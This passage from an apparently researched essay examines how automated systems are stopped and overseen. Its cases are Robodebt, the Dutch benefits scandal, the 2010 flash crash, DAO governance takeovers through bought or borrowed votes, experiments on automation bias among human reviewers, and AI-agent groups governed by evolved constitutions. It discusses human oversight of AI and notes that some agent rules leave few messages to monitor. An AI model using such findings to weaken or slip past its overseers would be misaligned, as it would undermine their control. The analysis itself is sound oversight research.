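In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had wronged parents who used one childminding agency and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman published similar criticism that August. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, kept upholding the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed proportionate repayments. The statute had not changed, so the authority and the judges could presumably have read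 it this way much earlier.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself, which had demanded a hard line on fraud. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. The resignation was a dramatic form of accountability, but it came more than a year after the all-or-nothing rule had ended. Mark Rutte, the prime minister who resigned, won the election two months later and formed another government. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

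### A new law that never reached the software

A newer Australian case involved no known deception at the start. Job seekers there must attend appointments and apply for jobs to keep their benefits. Until April 2022, the law required the government to reduce or cancel the payments of people who repeatedly failed to do this without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. But the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse.

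The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had lost their payments in this way by July 2024. The employment department's policy staff had assumed its lawyers understood the software, and the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. In April 2021, Services Australia, which made the payments, had asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet, but it then accepted the department's assurance that nothing would need to change.

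The head of the department finally paused the cancellations, but only under one section of the law. The system cancelled payments for another 45 people under a related section before officials paused those cancellations too in September. Suber warned Nomic players that a program must be as easy to change as the rules, and his warning also applies to a national government here. Parliament had also ordered the department to issue rules protecting people who used its digital services, but three years later the department had not issued them.

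### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund's program had started to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program's rule was to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

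High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began to sell, often to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in many new buyers, and the fund's program sold faster because volume had risen. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, for example, a program with this rule raises its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700. As with the two Amazon booksellers, each program could follow its instructions and still make the problem worse.

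In one period of about 15 seconds the price fell by 1.7 percent, which was too fast for a committee to meet and barely long enough for a trader to work out what was happening. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds because prices were about to move too far. The pause broke the feedback between the programs without anyone having to switch one off. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the fund's program went on selling until 2:51, by then in a rising market.

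The exchange, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. It had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators agreed, and the timing supports this account. Shares had no comparable pause, and the market-wide halt did not take effect. Some large companies' shares briefly sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

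Regulators quickly extended automatic halts to individual shares. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC, CFTC issues report on May 6, 2010* (2010) quotes the official explanation that a pause gives people time to reconsider their strategies and reset their programs. Under the first version, a large company's shares stopped trading for five minutes if the price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. From 2013 a new system also blocked trades too far from the recent average price. The market-wide halts also became more sensitive. Trading now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent, which happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

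### Why it helps to agree on a stop in advance

The exchange had decided before the crash what would trigger a pause, how long it would last and how trading would restart. It could therefore act without first establishing who was selling or whether anyone had broken a rule. This mattered because the causes took years to investigate. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing fake orders that had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty the next year to related offences.

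To stop Robodebt, officials had to accept that a scheme some of them had helped design or defend was unlawful. The government expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so stopping meant giving up some of those savings and probably paying refunds. Under such pressure, officials can easily delay by asking for another legal opinion. A rule pausing debt collection whenever too many debts turned out to be wrong would not have required anyone to admit fault.

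In Michigan, such a rule could have been as simple as pausing automatic findings if at least five of ten randomly chosen cases were wrong. With a true error rate of 93 percent, the chance that the sample would fail to trigger the pause is about 1 in 50,000. Staff would have had to investigate the ten cases properly, but that is little work for a state agency accusing tens of thousands of people of fraud.

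A badly designed stop can cause trouble. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first week, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators then suspended it. A stop also needs a reasonably harmless fallback. A debt collection system can be paused because the government can collect genuine debts a few months late, but pausing a benefits system leaves families without money they need while engineers look for a fault.

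The conditions for restarting matter too. Robodebt's 2017 pause did not require an independent test before restarting, so the scheme could resume after an investigation that officials had misled. A commitment to pause at a given error threshold also does not really bind an agency head who can raise the threshold whenever it is about to trigger a pause.

### From first warning to stop

| System | First warning with a clear date | Stop | Time between | What stopped it |
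|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, November 2014 | November 2019 | 5 years | Court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice |
| MiDAS | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | August 2015 | 4 months | The agency, under legal and public pressure |
| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | Internal legal advice, March 2017 | October 2019 | 2 years 7 months | A new reading of the law by the highest administrative court |
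| Australian benefit cancellations | Services Australia's question, April 2021 | July 2024 | 3 years 3 months | The head of the department |
| Flash crash | Start of the large sale, 2:32 p.m. | 2:45:28 p.m. | 13 minutes 28 seconds | An automatic pause |

These times depend heavily on what counts as a warning. The Robodebt count starts in November 2014, before the scheme began, and the delay is 2 years and 10 months if counted from the public outcry of January 2017. Michigan's delay looks short partly because it is counted from a lawsuit, although claimants had been winning appeals before then. It is 22 months if counted from the launch of MiDAS. In the Netherlands, Palmen's advice concerned one group of parents, not the whole repayment rule. The flash crash figure overstates the delay because it is counted from a large sale, which is not necessarily a sign of danger, and the exchange's software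 acted almost immediately once prices reached its limit.

Even by the shorter counts, the benefits systems ran for months or years after someone had pointed out a serious problem. The department running Robodebt received the information early but corrected almost nothing, unlike the minister in the earlier delay calculation, who can overcorrect when information arrives late.

### Could officials have stopped the software?

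Officials who tried to stop the software mostly succeeded, which suggests that it was not beyond their control. Australia paused Robodebt's online system in January 2017 and ended averaging with an announcement in 2019. Michigan stopped its automatic findings by putting employees back into the process. Dutch staff made the repayment decisions themselves.

The best evidence for a technical loss of control comes from the Australian benefit cancellations, where 45 people lost payments after the order to pause. In a June 2025 review, the consultancy Deloitte found that the system had become increasingly unstable, and said it could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. The flash crash also moved too fast for people to supervise for a few minutes. But people kept control in a broader sense, because they had designed the trading pause and could extend it to other markets afterwards.

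Software still made these failures worse. It let Robodebt contact as many people in a week as staff had investigated in a year, and it cut out of the process employees who might have noticed that a claimant had only worked until December. But unlawful methods can last without that kind of automation. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains that before the law changed in December 2020, officials also used "income apportionment", which divided earnings between neighbouring benefit fortnights where the law did not allow it. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025), the possibly affected debts are 19 years old on average, so a typical one arose about nine years before Robodebt began.

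The cases better fit the alternative explanation, that officials could change the software but lacked information, an incentive or a duty to listen. Which of these was missing differed from case to case. The two teams responsible for the benefit cancellations lacked information because neither understood what the other knew. Some Robodebt officials had the information but also had strong reasons to ignore it, and they kept it from the Cabinet and the Ombudsman, who might have acted on it. Michigan's agency also had a poor incentive, because the penalties it collected went into a fund that helped pay its running costs.

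Australian law required the head of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody enforced this, and the department running Robodebt did not pass on decisions it disliked. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important tribunal rulings, opening the government's algorithms to independent experts, and legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. This rule would have required a decision on the law firm's draft by November 2018, a year before the scheme ended.

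## Online organisations that vote on their own code

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is an online body whose rules are software that its members can change by vote. This is meant to prevent gaps between the written rules and the code, like the one in Australia, where parliament changed "must" to "may" in its benefits law but the software kept cancelling payments because nobody changed the code. DAOs are the closest existing case of an automated system that runs on collective, revisable rules. Most of the large ones manage financial services such as lending or currency trading.

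### From proposal to execution

A DAO's software runs on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers each keep an identical copy of. The programs on it, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out under set conditions. Members hold tokens, which usually carry one vote each. Anyone can buy these tokens, often anonymously.

Suppose a lending DAO has 10 million tokens, and a member wants to lower its interest rate from 6 to 5 percent. In a typical design, the change goes through these steps:

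1. The member needs a minimum holding, say 100,000 tokens, to make a proposal. It contains the exact instructions that the software will run, along with a description in words.
2. Voting opens after two days, so that other members have time to read the proposal.
3. Voting lasts three days. The proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against and the votes for it reach a quorum, say 400,000.
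4. Anyone can then ask the software to check the result. If the proposal has passed, a second delay of two days begins, and people who dislike the change can withdraw their money.
5. Anyone can trigger the instructions, and the rate falls to 5 percent. No official has to agree.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 active public DAOs with the largest treasuries. Half vote on the blockchain, roughly as described above. The other half vote on a separate website, where voting is free, and depend on a few trusted people to carry out the result, who can block a proposal by not carrying it out.

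Token holders in a DAO can vote to change the quorum, the delays and other voting rules, just as they can vote to change the interest rate. This makes a DAO a bit like Nomic, a game in which players vote on changes to the rules, except that real money is at stake.

In October 2026 a DAO called Abracadabra ran into a real version of Ross's puzzle about whether an amendment rule can amend itself. Harrison (2026) reports in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that a proposal to close the DAO needed a quorum of 3 billion votes. According to the proposal, only about 1 billion tokens existed, and nobody could reach the former team members who could correct the quorum. The proposal therefore lowered its own quorum to 30 percent of the tokens, or about 300 million, which were worth $26,000. It received 396 million votes and so passed under its own terms, although the voting website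 shows it as rejected.

Only two wallets voted. The DAO's treasury cast 296 million votes, and the proposal's author cast the other 100 million, almost all of which the author had bought, mostly with treasury money. The plan would pay holders of the DAO's digital currency about four cents on the dollar, and a critic had called an earlier version "treasury looting". Nobody could meet the old quorum, so somebody had to break the rule to change it, but the person who broke it also wrote the new rule and helped supply the votes.

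### The DAO and the fork of 2016

The first famous DAO was called The DAO. It was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain whose investors were supposed to vote on what to finance. *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (DuPont, 2017) reports that between 10,000 and 20,000 people put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, in four weeks. This was about 14 percent of all ether and worth roughly $250 million. About 900 lines of code controlled the fund.

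The computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer and two colleagues called for a moratorium on The DAO in late May 2016. In *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, Sirer (2026) recalls that the first warning sign was in the governance, not the code. Investors who wanted their money back had to create a "child DAO" and go through several waiting periods and votes. Other people worried about a conflict of interest, because the company that designed The DAO was also behind the most popular proposal for spending its money.

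On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund. Sirer compares the flaw to a cash machine that pays out before it deducts the money from the account. A customer with 100 ether could withdraw it all 20 times before the balance updated, and receive 2,000. The software ran as written throughout, and the attacker took nearly 3.7 million ether, worth about $60 million.

The DAO's own procedure was little help, since a proposal needed at least two weeks of debate. Currency exchanges and well-known programmers intervened instead, and some of the programmers launched counter-attacks to move the remaining ether to safety. DuPont, who was following The DAO from the inside and had hoped to use it to run a charity for killer whales, observed that people fell back on personal ties and negotiated "with nary a line of code in sight".

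The attacker had to wait too, because the stolen ether was in a child DAO with its own delays. This gave Ethereum's users about a month to overrule The DAO from outside. A blockchain's ledger is whatever the computers running it agree on, so if enough of their owners install software with different balances, the balances change, which programmers call a hard fork.

Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that no single entity could decide whether to fork Ethereum. The foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, held a poll weighted by ether to choose the default setting in its software. About 87 percent of the weighted vote favoured the fork, but the voters held less than 6 percent of all ether. Todd had asked in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* how anyone could measure support in "the community" or know that a poll was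 not rigged.

The fork took effect on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's investors could withdraw their money. Buterin (2016) estimated in *Hard Fork Completed* that 85 percent of miners, the people whose computers add entries to the ledger, followed it. In one group of miners, 65 percent of the votes were against supporting the fork, but the group joined anyway because the other large groups had and it did not want to lose income. Six days later, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation was putting its resources behind the new ledger. A minority kept the old ledger, on which the attacker still had the ether, and called it Ethereum Classic. Sirer puts its value today at far less than 1 percent of Ethereum's.

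The episode fits Suber's view that rules depend on acceptance. People had described the ledger as unchangeable, but it changed once most of those running it accepted a different version. The episode also shows that the people who run the machines can control an automated system even when its own members cannot.

But relying on this kind of rescue would be a mistake. In this case, about a seventh of all ether was at stake, so almost everyone on the network had a reason to care, and the attacker could not withdraw the ether quickly. When an accident froze about 500,000 ether in 2017, Ethereum's users did not agree on a second rescue. People outside an organisation who can return stolen money can also take money from those who did nothing wrong. The rescue also left a few people with a lot of discretion. Nearly ten years later, owners had still not claimed about 75,000 ether, worth more than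 $220 million, and the people in charge of it decided to spend it on Ethereum's security, according to DL News.

### Who holds the votes

In 2023 Johnnatan Messias and colleagues found that ten voters held 57.86 percent of the voting power in Compound, a lending DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), and 44.72 percent in Uniswap, which runs a currency exchange. Later work by an overlapping group, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this is normal. In blockchain records from September 2025, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs studied.

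Some of this concentration comes from rules that DAOs introduced for other reasons. In 36 of the 48, holders must register before they can vote, and on average only 21 percent of eligible tokens are registered. At that level, 11 percent of eligible tokens is enough for a majority. Commercial exchanges hold many of the unregistered tokens for their customers. In 2022 Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote in Uniswap, but withdrew after a public outcry and said the registration had been a mistake.

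Most of the DAOs also let holders delegate their votes to somebody who follows the debates more closely. This raises participation but can concentrate power further. In Gitcoin, the ten largest delegates had 19.5 percentage points more of the vote than the ten largest direct voters. In about 40 percent of the DAOs with delegation, the difference was negligible because few holders delegated their votes.

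These figures describe wallets, and one person can have several, so the true concentration may be higher. An exchange can also hold tokens for thousands of customers in a single wallet.

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study in the journal Management Science, examines whether concentrated token ownership does any harm. In its model, a large holder can profit from a proposal that hurts everyone else, but needs enough votes to pass it. Buying tokens to get those votes pushes up their price, and the holder's tokens lose value if the proposal damages the DAO.

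Suppose a proposal would give one holder $30 million and reduce the total value of the tokens by $40 million. The holder needs half the votes to pass it. Because buying pushes up the price, the holder would pay $1 million more than the tokens are worth to add 10 percent of all tokens to their holding, $4 million more to add 20 percent, and $16 million more to add 40 percent.

| Share at the start | Loss on tokens held at the vote | Extra cost of buying votes | Net result |
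|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $16 million | −$6 million |
| 30% | $20 million | $4 million | +$6 million |
| 80% | $32 million | $0 | −$2 million |

A holder with 30 percent of the votes is more dangerous than one with a much smaller or much larger share. A small holder would have to buy too many votes, and a very large holder already owns most of what he would be stealing.

The study then used data on 570 DAOs from July 2020 to September 2024. It measured the concentration of voting power by squaring each voter's share and adding the squares, so ten equal voters score 0.1 and a single voter scores 1. When this score was one standard deviation higher, the money users had deposited grew 3.9 percentage points less in the following week. Growth was lowest when a large holder had a medium-sized share, as the model predicts.

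The direction of this result is believable, but the size seems too large to take literally. A loss of 3.9 percent a week would wipe out 87 percent of the deposits in a year. Small voters may also leave a DAO that is already failing, which would make its votes more concentrated. The study reduced this concern by controlling for lasting differences between DAOs, and it found similar results when it predicted concentration from free distributions of tokens. Deposits are only a rough measure of whether a DAO is well run, because people also move their money to wherever the interest is highest.

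### Takeovers by bought and borrowed votes

In some DAOs, attackers have spent far less to take control than the treasury held. Beanstalk, a DAO behind a digital currency, lost roughly $182 million in April 2022. The attacker borrowed enough money to control a majority of the votes, passed a proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. Beanstalk measured voting power at the time of the vote and had no effective delay between passing the proposal and executing it.

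The attempt on Compound in July 2024 was slower. A group using several wallets bought or borrowed more than 680,000 tokens over several months. Opposition fell with each of its three proposals, probably because members expected the third to fail like the others. Pahari and colleagues found that 82 percent of the votes in favour of the third proposal arrived in the last 34 minutes, and it passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. The proposal would have moved tokens worth about $24 million into a fund that the group favoured. The group dropped the plan after negotiating with other members, so Compound lost nothing. Compound's members then voted to let a panel of trusted people veto proposals.

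In September 2026 a member of Compound accused the foundation that supports the organisation of misusing $8.42 million worth of a digital currency to buy 344,780 tokens, according to *Compound Foundation accused of 'misappropriating' DAO funds* (Harrison, 2026). The foundation allegedly did this to gain votes on two important proposals. Nobody has established that the accusation is true.

Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts at least seven takeovers between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, but other sources support its account of the largest ones.

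BonkDAO accounts for about nine-tenths of the total. It said a "malicious governance proposal" had drained an estimated $20 million from its treasury, in a statement quoted in The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026). It also said it had identified the exchange wallets used to buy tokens beforehand, according to The Defiant's *BonkDAO treasury drained of $20M via malicious proposal*. By Blockaid's figures, the attacker paid about $4.4 million for tokens and needed only 1 percent of the supply to pass the proposal. The proposal's description hid its real purpose.

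Weber noted that an office tends to carry on after it has fulfilled its task, as happened with BarnBridge, a lending service that shut down in 2023 but whose contracts and voting system stayed active. Revoke.cash's *BarnBridge Governance Attack* explains that so few people still had votes that an attacker could pass a proposal with about $600 worth of tokens, and nobody voted against it. The attacker gained control of software that former customers had allowed to move their money, and took about $777,000 from roughly 50 wallets. BlockSec's *~$1.35M Lost* (2026) reports almost the same loss and also attributes it to the decision to leave the voting system running.

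| DAO | Date | Loss | Main missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk | April 2022 | About $182 million | A delay before execution; a rule against counting borrowed votes |
| Compound | July 2024 | None in the end | A veto; extra time after a late surge of votes |
| Token of Power | June 2026 | About $1.6 million | A delay; limits on creating new tokens |
| BonkDAO | July 2026 | About $20 million | A delay; a higher quorum |
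| BarnBridge | July 2026 | About $0.8 million | An end to the voters' powers when the service closed |

These were cases of capture, and in most of them the voting software worked as designed. BonkDAO's rules allowed anyone who bought enough votes to empty the treasury immediately, so better code would not have protected it.

### What the safeguards cost

A delay before execution gives other people time to notice a bad proposal. In August 2026 Binance said it had helped stop a suspicious proposal aimed at a treasury of about $1.2 million, less than 48 hours before it could take effect (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). But of the 24 large DAOs that vote on the blockchain, nine have no such delay, and the others wait only one to three days.

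Delays hold up good proposals too. If members of the lending DAO in the earlier example discovered a flaw like The DAO's, they would need seven days to fix it through an ordinary vote, and an attacker could exploit it throughout that time. A delay is also useless if nobody checks proposals during it.

A quorum makes a takeover more expensive, but it can halt a DAO when members lose interest or, as in Abracadabra, when the threshold no longer makes sense. Like other amendment rules, a quorum can make change too easy or too hard, but the right threshold for a DAO also changes with turnout and the token's price.

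Some DAOs have rules against a last-minute surge of votes. Three of the 48 extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and on the last day of voting Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. Either rule might have prevented Compound's scare, though the first can delay a decision and the second limits when people can vote in favour.

Holding requirements make voters lock up their tokens, so that anyone who damages the DAO also loses money. Pahari and colleagues found that no DAO in their sample with this rule had suffered a takeover by bought votes. The Management Science study found that deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week in DAOs with lock-ups, although many of these DAOs also pay people to lock up tokens, and the payments alone could attract deposits. BarnBridge's attacker also had to lock up tokens, but had only $600 at risk.

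Lock-ups favour people who can spare the money. In Curve, a trading DAO, a token locked for four years carries four times as many votes as one locked for one year. A member who may need her savings next year therefore has much less say than someone with the same number of tokens who won't. Many members avoid the problem by handing their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them up, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, now has 53 percent of the votes in Curve, although the lock-up rule was meant to give power to committed members.

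An emergency veto has the best record against takeovers. Of the 28 attacks on DAOs in an earlier survey, Pahari and colleagues identified ten in which somebody acquired enough tokens to try to force a proposal through. Five of these failed, all because a trusted person or group could block the proposal. In one of the successful attacks, a group had a veto but didn't use it. The sample is small and leaves out any attackers who gave up when they saw that a DAO had a veto.

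The veto makes members unequal, because a few people can overrule everyone else. In a DAO called Venus, most of the votes supported a proposal that would have given its backers control of the treasury, and the holder of the veto cancelled it. That was probably the right decision, but the same person could have cancelled a proposal to abolish the veto. SuperRare, which runs an art market, reduces this danger by regularly electing the people who carry out its decisions and checking the candidates' identities.

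### Tokens and citizens

We can learn very little about democracies from the figures on concentration. A citizen has one vote and can't sell it, and the secret ballot makes it hard for a buyer to check how the seller voted. DAO votes are mostly public and anyone can buy them. A company is a closer comparison, but someone who buys 51 percent of a company's shares still can't legally empty its bank account. Companies also don't vote with their own shares, whereas Abracadabra's treasury cast most of the votes to close it.

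Voters in a DAO also have different incentives from voters in a democracy. Somebody who takes over a DAO can sell the tokens the next day, while most citizens have to live with the government they choose. DxDao is more like a democracy because members can't sell their votes, and its largest voter has only about 5 percent of the voting power. But one DAO isn't enough evidence to show that the ban on selling votes is why no voter has a larger share.

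Some of these mechanisms should also apply to public institutions. A small organised group can win an obscure local ballot because hardly anyone else votes, which is also why $600 was enough in BarnBridge. A public body that keeps its legal powers after people stop paying attention to it is a risk whether or not its votes are for sale.

DAOs are better evidence about what happens when software carries out collective decisions. Voting on the blockchain removes the official who might refuse an order, which is what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar feared AI would do in governments. But 33 of the 48 large DAOs have ended up giving a person or group the power to stop a proposal that has won the vote.

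## Experiments with human overseers and groups of AI agents

The vetoes that saved several DAOs worked because somebody recognised a harmful proposal in time. Experimenters test whether people can do the same with machine decisions by giving them computer advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how many errors they correct. More recently, researchers have let groups of AI agents write and vote on their own rules, which gives a first look at institutions without human staff.

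### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer can accept a machine's wrong answer or reject a right one. Researchers call too much deference to machines "automation bias" and too much distrust "algorithm aversion". Laws that require human review are mostly a response to the first problem, but the second can do just as much damage.

Suppose software decides 1,000 housing claims and gets 100 wrong. A caseworker reviews them all and corrects 60 of the 100 errors, but she also overturns 90 of the 900 correct decisions. Although she corrected most of the software's errors, the total rises from 100 to 130. When software is wrong 10 percent of the time, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. When it is wrong half the time, she only has to be more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a right one.

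Human review should therefore help most where the software is very inaccurate, as in Michigan, and may make an accurate system worse. But this conclusion assumes that all errors are equally bad. An office might accept some extra overpayments to avoid refusing people who need housing.

### Experiments with citizens and civil servants

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, and the second, with 904, participants were not significantly more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

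The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a minority with a bad reputation, whoever had made the prediction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence". A reviewer who behaved this way would correct some of a biased system's mistakes but let through the worst ones, those that harm the minority.

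The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so officials may simply differ from other citizens. The comparison with a human expert can show that people don't defer to a computer more than to an expert, but they may still defer too much to both.

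### What the law asks of reviewers

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can get around such a rule by having an employee approve every decision without reading it. Fourteen emphasise that officials may use their own discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

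The evidence Green collected suggests that discretion often fails. Police in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly overrode software that estimates a defendant's risk, but often to detain people it had recommended releasing. Several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

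Green concludes that these policies are harmful as well as ineffective, because they make a bad system look safe and shift blame to the employee who clicked "approve". He proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its reviewers can catch errors. The agency could use the algorithm only after a public review approved it.

Asking for evidence in advance is a good idea, and it would cost little compared with repaying hundreds of thousands of people. But Green's case against reviewers is a little too sweeping. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when a technical fault had given a family the wrong risk score. They could check the score against other information they had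 about the family.

### Who corrects the machine

The Allegheny result fits a pattern in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those they did at work. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no particular knowledge of the task, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Studies of online workers may therefore exaggerate how often a professional would accept a wrong answer. But a benefits office that pays its caseworkers per file closed gives them much the same incentive to work quickly.

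*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, 2025) tested the role of effort in a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections. An agency could therefore weaken its own safeguard by using a form that requires three extra fields to reject a decision but one click to accept it.

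Training may make overseers less likely to defer to advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made a judgement, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The public changed their answers more often than the cadets in every version of the experiment, though changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The cadets had been taught about AI, which may explain the gap, but they also differ from the public in age, education and much else, and the experiment did not test the cause.

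In the largest recent experiment with professionals, expertise did not help people reject discriminatory AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that participants were just as likely to follow either system. An earlier summary, EU Policy Lab (2024), states that they largely ignored the advice. If both accounts are right, participants were sceptical of AI advice, but this did not help them tell a fair system from an unfair one. The fair system did make decisions less biased against one gender, so choosing a better system reduced bias in a way that human review did not.

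Estimates of how common automation bias is vary across these experiments, partly because the participants and tasks are very different. The findings are more consistent about what reviewers need for review to work: independent information, time, and a reason to care about the result. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers must know they are allowed to override the system and be able to do so without harming their careers, and that their training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

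An agency could also use such cases after training. If the benefits office secretly added 50 wrong decisions a month to its caseworkers' files and they corrected only 10, the minister would know within weeks that the review was not working. The office should also add some correct decisions, because caseworkers could otherwise score perfectly by rejecting everything.

In all these experiments, participants had only a narrow kind of control: they corrected one decision at a time and could not change the system. Australia's benefits tribunal corrected many debts raised under Robodebt, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income. Good reviewers can protect the people whose files they see, but to protect everyone else, somebody has to use those corrections to change the rule.

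### Rules that software found by trial and error

Researchers who study groups of AI agents often give them a "constitution", a short list of rules that each agent reads before it acts. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, looked for the best constitution by trial and error. Six agents in two teams moved around a small grid, gathered wood, stone and gems, and delivered them to two building projects. They could also attack or rob one another. Every ten turns, a part of the program called the "Overseer" eliminated the agent that had delivered least.

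A language model proposed changes to the constitutions, the program tested each new version in the game, and the best versions became the starting point for further changes. After 30 rounds of this, Kumar and colleagues compared the winner with other constitutions on a "stability score":

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C, or zero if the result is negative

P is productivity, V is the share of AI agents still alive at the end, and C is the amount of conflict, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the Overseer removes four of the six agents, V can be at most one-third and S at most 0.6.

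General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest, with a line on what each meant in the game, scored 0.249. A constitution that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote for the game scored 0.332, and the winner of the search scored 0.556. The winning rules were much more concrete. For example, one was to deliver any resources before doing anything else. Messages to other AI agents made up 62 percent of actions under the general advice and less than 1 percent under the winning rules.

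The search had a large advantage because it could repeatedly test its rules in the game later used to judge them. Still, the same model was nearly twice as productive under the winning rules as under Claude's, which is good evidence that rules can matter a lot even when the AI agents stay the same. The winning rules are short and readable, which might help a human overseer, but the agents hardly talk under them, so there are few messages to monitor.

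### Should the group write its own rules?

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules from this kind of search with rules that the AI agents made themselves. In 180 runs, groups of six agents had no constitution, a fixed one from the search, or a blank one. Groups with a blank constitution could propose amendments every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote.

One of the three games was a public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation. In each round, every player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. A token in the pool becomes 1.5 tokens for the group but only 0.25 for the player who gave it, so each player earns more by keeping their tokens. Players can also spend a token to take three away from another player.

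| What the six players do | Each contributor ends with | Free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 10 | 15 | – |
| Five contribute, one keeps 10 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| The same, and each contributor pays 1 token to punish | 11.5 | 7.5 |

Punishment turns the free rider's 7.5-token gain from keeping everything into a 7.5-token loss. The search found this solution, producing a constitution that required players to contribute all 10 tokens and punish anyone who did not. Groups with this constitution had an average stability score of 0.472, compared with 0.376 for groups that made their own rules and 0.336 for groups with none. The search also scored highest in a grid game like the earlier one, but the three methods did about equally well in a trading game.

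Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without changing the fixed constitution. At 0.75, contributing reduces the group's total tokens, because six players who put in everything get back only 7.5 tokens each.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Own rules | Fixed rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

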